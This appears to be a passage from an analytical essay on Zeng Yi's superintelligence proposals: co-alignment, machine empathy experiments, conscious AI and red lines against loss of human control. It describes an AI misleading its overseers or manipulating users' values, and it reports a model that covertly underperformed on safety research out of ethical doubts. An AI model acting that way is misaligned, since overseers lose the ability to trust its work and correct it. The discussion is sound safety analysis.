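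Zeng could answer, following Wang Yangming's doctrine of the unity of knowledge and action, that someone who isn't moved by another's pain hasn't really grasped it. But then we could recognise superior empathy only from how a system behaves, and could not predict it from the system's other abilities.

Zeng doesn't consistently rely on the inference. One of the eleven principles requires AGI and superintelligence to match or surpass humans in empathy, which would be unnecessary if intelligence guaranteed it. Zeng's slides include the danger that self-evolving AI will "change its goal". In the China Daily interview, Zeng hopes for a "super-altruistic" superintelligence, then asks what happens if it is "super-malevolent" instead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had carried a similar warning that AI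 could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

### The ant argument

Zeng's other reason for hope depends on human behaviour. The drafters wrote in 2023 that if humans can't live in harmony with existing life, new and more intelligent life becomes less likely to live in harmony with humans. Zeng illustrated this in the November 2025 lecture at Yenching Academy, saying that when generative AI models are asked about the relationship between ants and people, they usually list uses for ants, as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient in jam. Zeng's point was that people who fear what a superintelligence might do to them should ask whether they ever thought of protecting ants.

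Many people in China seem to combine this hope with fear. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report 1,032 valid responses to a 2021 survey about AI at or above the human level. About 69% thought such AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, and 68% thought it posed an existential risk. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have believed both. Some respondents wrote that coexistence would depend mainly on humans. The researchers shared the questionnaire through WeChat and invited experts to take part, so the sample doesn't represent the whole country.

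The ant argument is hard to dismiss as a moral challenge, but as a prediction it needs some way that our treatment of ants could affect a superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the quality of human data, the way humanity coexists with nature, and the way people interact with AI will "fundamentally determine" how superintelligence treats us.

Imitation is the most plausible route. The answer about jam shows how it could work, since a model trained on human writing picks up human habits of thought. But human writing also describes nature reserves and Buddhist precepts against killing, and it's hard to know which parts would influence a superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues also want superintelligence to discard human "biases and selfishness". If it can do that, our record with ants doesn't determine how it will behave.

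Reciprocity is another possible route. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "value symbiosis" between humans and AI, based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. This could give an AI a reason to treat us well if we treat it well and have something to offer, but it gives the AI no reason to repay us for our kindness to ants. Reciprocity may also fail once one side is much stronger. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues, more hopefully, that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other, but its argument concerns agents that all have power. A much stronger agent can harm a weaker one even while ignoring it, as builders do when they pour concrete over ants' nests.

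A superintelligence might also reason from precedent and treat humans by the standard they apply to weaker life. But it would first have to care about fairness, which the argument was supposed to establish. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation*, which Zeng led in 2022, call for AI to become less human-centred and more "ecocentric". They forbid unnecessary suffering and single out for protection endangered species that have close emotional connections with humans, among others. The 2023 principles allow "humane and sustainable exploitation" of natural life. A superintelligence that applied these rules to humans could exploit us humanely and give extra protection to the people it felt close to.

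The 2025 paper concedes that there is "no guarantee" of harmony. Our treatment of weaker life might influence early systems that learn from us, but it gives little protection against a superintelligence that can revise what it learned.

### Whether to build conscious AI

The Artificial Consciousness principle assumes that a machine can be conscious. Wang and Ma defend that assumption with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. A mousetrap, for example, is anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state bodily damage causes and that causes the usual reactions, so a computer could have it as well as a brain. Wang and Ma also argue that giving AI compassion and human consciousness early would probably prevent superintelligence from wiping out or enslaving humanity.

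In the best-known objection, the Chinese room, John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols they don't understand. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Wang and Ma reply that a robot that links words to what it sees and does would understand them. That is a fair answer about meaning, but it doesn't show that the robot feels anything.

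Even if functionalism is true, it shows only that conscious AI is possible. Cruel people are conscious, so the safety argument must depend mostly on compassion, and an unconscious system that reliably protected people might be just as safe. Zeng would doubt that any system could be reliable without real understanding. But in the 2026 interview, "autonomous consciousness" is one reason given for why superintelligence would be harder to control, which fits poorly with the 2023 claim that consciousness makes decisions safer.

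Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, called in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His main concern is that a conscious system with a model of itself could suffer, and since software is easy to copy, there could be a vast amount of suffering before anyone recognised it. This concern bears directly on Zeng's programme, which starts by giving AI a sense of self.

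The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise against building AI whose moral status is unclear. People may sacrifice human interests by giving rights to an object that feels nothing, or gravely wrong a system that does feel by denying it rights. The drafters want developers to realise consciousness "gradually", at different levels, which would produce such unclear cases. The engineers at the power grid could have an AGI that might be slightly conscious, and would have to decide whether to shut it down without knowing whether it could be harmed.

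## Co-alignment, machine empathy and human control

The 2023 principles describe how living AI should behave, but not how to make it behave that way. In 2025 Zeng and a larger group proposed super co-alignment, in which humans and superintelligent AI shape shared values together and both change.

Zeng and colleagues start from the weaknesses of current training. Training on human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superintelligence drafted two economic plans that no economist could follow, raters would pick the one that sounded better, and training would reward plans for sounding good.

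Researchers have also tried letting a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In an experiment the paper cites, a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this will work for superintelligence, because a strong model may deceive a supervisor too weak to notice, and a superintelligence may not want to remain a learner.

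These doubts are most serious where no exact standard exists, as with the fairness of a pension reform, which no existing program can check. Where there is an exact standard, a weak supervisor can sometimes oversee strong work. For example, a simple program can check a mathematical proof that its programmer could never have found.

The paper also criticises assistance games, in which an AI is unsure what people want and has to find out from them, for relying only on human feedback. That criticism is less convincing, because this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to accept correction, which an AI confident in its own morality may lack.

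### Two layers of alignment

The proposal combines external oversight with intrinsic alignment. In external oversight, humans and automated tools would check and correct an AI, with humans making the final decisions. Automated tests would search for cases where its values differ from people's, and methods for reading its internal workings would help locate the cause. The safeguards would change as AI became more capable and human ethics developed.

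Intrinsic alignment is good conduct that comes from an AI's own sense of self, understanding of others and empathy. Zeng thinks moral knowledge requires a self, so engineers would start there. They would then add theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel) and affective empathy (sharing others' feelings). Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to develop from these abilities, followed by moral reasoning.

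Each layer is meant to catch the other's failures. Suppose a care robot has orders to keep an old man from falling. If it doesn't understand him, it might lock his wheelchair's brakes all day because nobody has told it not to. A robot that understood what confinement is like would look for another way to keep him safe. But an empathetic robot might hide a bad diagnosis to spare him distress, even though he wanted to know, and a human overseer would have to correct it. Zeng and colleagues accept that an AI's own idea of justice may not match human priorities in a dilemma.

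They also accept that theory of mind could help an AI deceive and manipulate its overseers. This one skill could defeat both layers, because a system that understands people well enough could tell overseers what they want to hear and imitate an empathy it doesn't have.

Both layers have to start while AI is still controllable, because people can still correct their mistakes then. Zeng and colleagues compare this with teaching a child. An AI that learned empathy early, from its own experience, should stay considerate towards humans and weaker AI as it grew stronger. But a child already has evolved social instincts, and Zeng's slides warn that self-evolving AI could change its goal. Early lessons give protection later only if they last, and in that case early mistakes will last too.

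### Rescue on a grid

Zeng and colleagues cite two experiments from their own group as initial demonstrations. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies emotional empathy with two agents on a grid. Agent A earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 point per step. Agent B wanders through a danger zone and turns from green to red when in distress. A can relieve B by going to a rescue square, but loses points for the extra steps.

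A first explores alone. When it meets danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its own colour turns red, and the network strengthens the connections between the feeling and the sight of red. Later, the sight of a red B makes the same neurons fire in A. This suppresses a simulated form of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and the level recovers when B turns green. A learns from the sum of two rewards:

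total reward = own-task reward + empathy reward

empathy reward = 30 × (dopamine firing − predicted dopamine firing)

The experiment varied A's empathy by damping its emotion neurons. With empathy at 95%, A helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below in none. Helping began when the empathy reward was roughly 9 points, compared with 10 for A's own goal, or about 47% of the total reward.

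The designers therefore decide how kind A is. They also gave it the principle of "never remaining indifferent to others in distress" and increased the weight of the empathy reward so that altruism would come first. The experiment shows that a brain-like circuit can act on this priority, but the priority didn't emerge from the agent's sense of self.

In another test, three agents shared a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent 6 points but took 4 points from the agent that cleared it. The empathy model outperformed four others, including DQN, a standard method that learns from reward alone.

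| Method | Average number of drifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Empathy model | 8.5 |
| Agents that share their rewards | 6.71 |
| Agents that dislike unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Empathic DQN, which imagines being in another agent's place | 4.59 |
| DQN | 4.28 |

An agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points, so the game tests willingness to go first more than self-sacrifice.

Empathy also made the agent easy to exploit. When B sometimes faked distress, A performed 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones over ten trials, and reached its own goal in only four. The researchers then had A compare B's surroundings with what had caused A's own distress. The useless rescues stopped, and A reached its goal in all ten trials. Zhao and colleagues note that this deception was easy to detect.

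In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested theory of mind on a 7-by-5 grid based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child inside. The agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, but gets no points for rescuing anyone or sparing vats.

Instead, the agent imagines many random goals and learns from experience how well each position would serve them. A position inside a vat serves them badly, because the agent gets stuck there. It then applies the same estimates to the other person's position:

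empathy reward = average of [*Q*(other's position, action) − *Q*(other's position, doing nothing)]

Here *Q* is the estimated value of taking an action from a position, and the average covers all the imagined goals. Smashing an occupied vat gives the person inside more options, so the agent is rewarded. A similar term penalises actions that reduce the agent's own options, which discourages needless smashing.

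In the four layouts with a trapped person, the full method rescued the person in at least 99.5% of the final training episodes. Without the empathy term, the rate was 0.3% or less. An agent trained only to reach the goal rescued the person at most 3.5% of the time in three of the layouts. In the other, it did so 98.7% of the time because the vat stood in its way, so its behavior there could be mistaken for consideration.

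These agents are very far from superintelligence. Zhao and colleagues' model has about 16,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the layer sizes Tong and colleagues list add up to about 33,000. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. The agents' world is also much simpler than the real one, since they choose from a short list of moves and can see exactly who needs help. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality.

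The assumption that others are like oneself may be a bigger obstacle than size. Getting stuck in a vat is bad for both the agent and the person. But an AI that engineers can pause and restore from a backup may learn that interruption is harmless. If it judged people by its own experience, it would badly misjudge what death means to them.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) found that simple agents shared food reliably only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's need affected the other. Perceiving a partner's need was not enough. This supports Zeng's emphasis on shared feeling, but it counts against the hope that a superintelligence will become kind simply by understanding people better.

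### Whether human values must change too

According to Zeng and colleagues, co-alignment requires success on both the AI side and the human side. The chance of success is then the chance that AI acquires suitable values multiplied by the chance that, if it does, humans change theirs too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI side has an 80% chance of succeeding. If humans also have to change, and have an independent 50% chance of doing so, the overall chance falls to 40%. If the two outcomes are linked, the overall chance could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, but it can't exceed the chance of the less likely outcome.

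This doesn't refute Zeng, because if human change is necessary, a plan that ignores it has no better odds. But it makes the evidence for that necessity very important. It also affects where people should put their effort, since Zeng's slides describe changing humans as the harder task. If the AI side has an 80% chance of success and the human side 20%, the overall chance is 16%. Perfecting the AI would raise that only to 20%, while doubling the human side's chance would raise it to 32%. Yet the 2025 paper has much more detail on changing AI than on changing people.

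History partly supports the claim that values must be able to change. An AI permanently aligned with the common values of 1700 might still defend slavery. But many moral changes come from applying old values to new facts. Someone who thinks it is wrong to cause suffering needs no new value to stop hurting an AI after learning that it can suffer. Zeng and colleagues do not say which human values are incompatible with a symbiotic society, so it is hard to tell how much they are asking people to give up.

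Co-alignment also creates an opportunity for manipulation, because an AI can close a gap between its values and ours by changing ours. If users complain that a companion AI keeps them away from their friends, it could stop the complaints by becoming less possessive or by persuading them that friends matter less. Zeng and colleagues want oversight systems to correct human biases too, so they need a way to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. At a minimum, people should know when an AI is trying to change their values and be free to reject the change.

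### Who has the last word

The 2025 paper gives humans the "ultimate decision" and envisions a superintelligence that stays "fundamentally human-centric". It also finds "no reasonable logic" that such a system should or would keep conventional human values.

Timing resolves part of the tension, because Zeng and colleagues propose that humans and AI design values together only once AI reaches AGI or superintelligence. Earlier systems could not take part. Humans can lead until then, but the paper does not explain who would decide when to start sharing the work.

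Another possibility is that a superintelligence helps shape values while humans keep a veto. But a veto over a far more capable system works only if the system respects it. Respect for human decisions would then have to persist while other human values changed, and the paper gives no reason to expect that.

The prediction that superintelligence will revise its values is also uncertain. An AI that cared about people could foresee that it would look after them less well if it stopped caring, so it would have a reason to keep that value. This would help the plan to teach empathy early but weaken the argument that human values must give way.

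In Xia's "value symbiosis", humans and AI should recognise each other's values as worthwhile and share enough experience to understand them, but they needn't agree on one set of values. Xia expects future machines with vulnerable bodies to develop their own values, which would differ between machine communities. Humans and machines should also occupy different niches to avoid competition. Machines might prefer deserts, for example, and depend on humans for electricity.

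Xia's proposal requires less of human values than Zeng's, but it places heavy limits on superintelligence. Xia would not let it control the production of every resource or become more general than humans. A superintelligence as Zeng defines it would already exceed the second limit.

### An AI that follows its conscience

Recent findings show how hard it is to rely on an AI's own moral judgement. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Even if the doubts were reasonable, hiding the poor work was a serious failure. An AI's moral judgement is much less useful if people can't tell when the AI is acting on it. A human researcher with such doubts could refuse openly, which would let colleagues answer the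 objection or find someone else to do the work.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. This makes an AI that is good without supervision more valuable, but also harder to identify.

Zeng replies that neither layer is enough alone. External oversight should set boundaries that an AI may not cross even for its own moral reasons, while intrinsic alignment should help it understand why those boundaries matter. His argument is a good reason not to rely on an AI's conscience, but the institute's finding suggests that external oversight, which is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, is getting weaker.

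### Red lines and going slower

A red line is something that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, must never do. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues present red lines as a protection that should still work if an AI's inner morality fails. Zeng wants both of the approaches they contrast: "constructive thinking", which starts from trust that humans and AI can reach harmony, and "preventive thinking", which starts from distrust.

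The paper describes a catastrophe in three stages: something triggers a fault, the AI begins to cause harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Its four proposed red lines are meant to interrupt this process:

- AI must not bypass or mislead effective human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone to carry out mass actions that could endanger society, such as mass surveillance or manipulation, without consent.
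- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental management without human authorisation.
- AI must not independently research technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or lack clear benefits for it.

The wording needs work, as the paper acknowledges. The paper has yet to define the "critical decisions" that humans must control, and an AI could gain great influence through social media without breaking any operating rule. More seriously, the first red line forbids AI even "the capability to bypass or mislead" oversight. The paper names theory of mind as one means of misleading people, yet intrinsic alignment would deliberately give AI that skill. Engineers would have to allow the skill and forbid its misuse, which is much harder to verify than a ban on the skill itself.

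In his slides, Zeng adds red lines for humans and calls for "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control". He also asks whether human control could itself bring catastrophe, and gives the example of one person steering three aircraft at once through a brain-computer interface. Control is meaningful only if people have the time and information to make a real decision, and this person, though formally in charge, may be unable to follow what each aircraft is doing.

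In the Yenching Academy lecture, Zeng supported the case for caution with a story about a military AI that tried to attack an officer who was stopping its mission. Zeng called it a true case, but it should not count as evidence. The published account gives no source, and the story closely resembles one that US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told in 2023 and then corrected, saying it was a thought experiment and no such test had taken place.

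Zeng has also urged governments and companies to be cautious. Zeng signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Beijing institute that Zeng leads also signed. The Global Call, set out on the website *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, is for governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. In a statement there, Zeng asks both humans and AI for "unity of knowing and acting", which echoes Wang Yangming.

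In the February 2026 interview, China Daily mentions another open letter, which called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, but does not name Zeng as a signatory. Zeng argues that it is "better to slow down a bit" to make AI safe than to seek quick success. Zeng thinks one country could build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone will take international cooperation. Going slower would also suit co-alignment, since Zeng thinks human minds change much more slowly than AI.

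The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that American researchers warn about. But Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

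The official approach is closer to human-centred AI than to Zeng's symbiosis. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that guidelines from May 2026 emphasise human leadership over AI. The same standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. The framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and requires that AI always remain under human control.

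Zeng would agree with both points. But the framework describes AI as a tool for raising productivity, and its governance principles call for people to control AI but not to adapt their values to it. The framework also puts innovation and development first, whereas Zeng says safety must come first in developing superintelligence.
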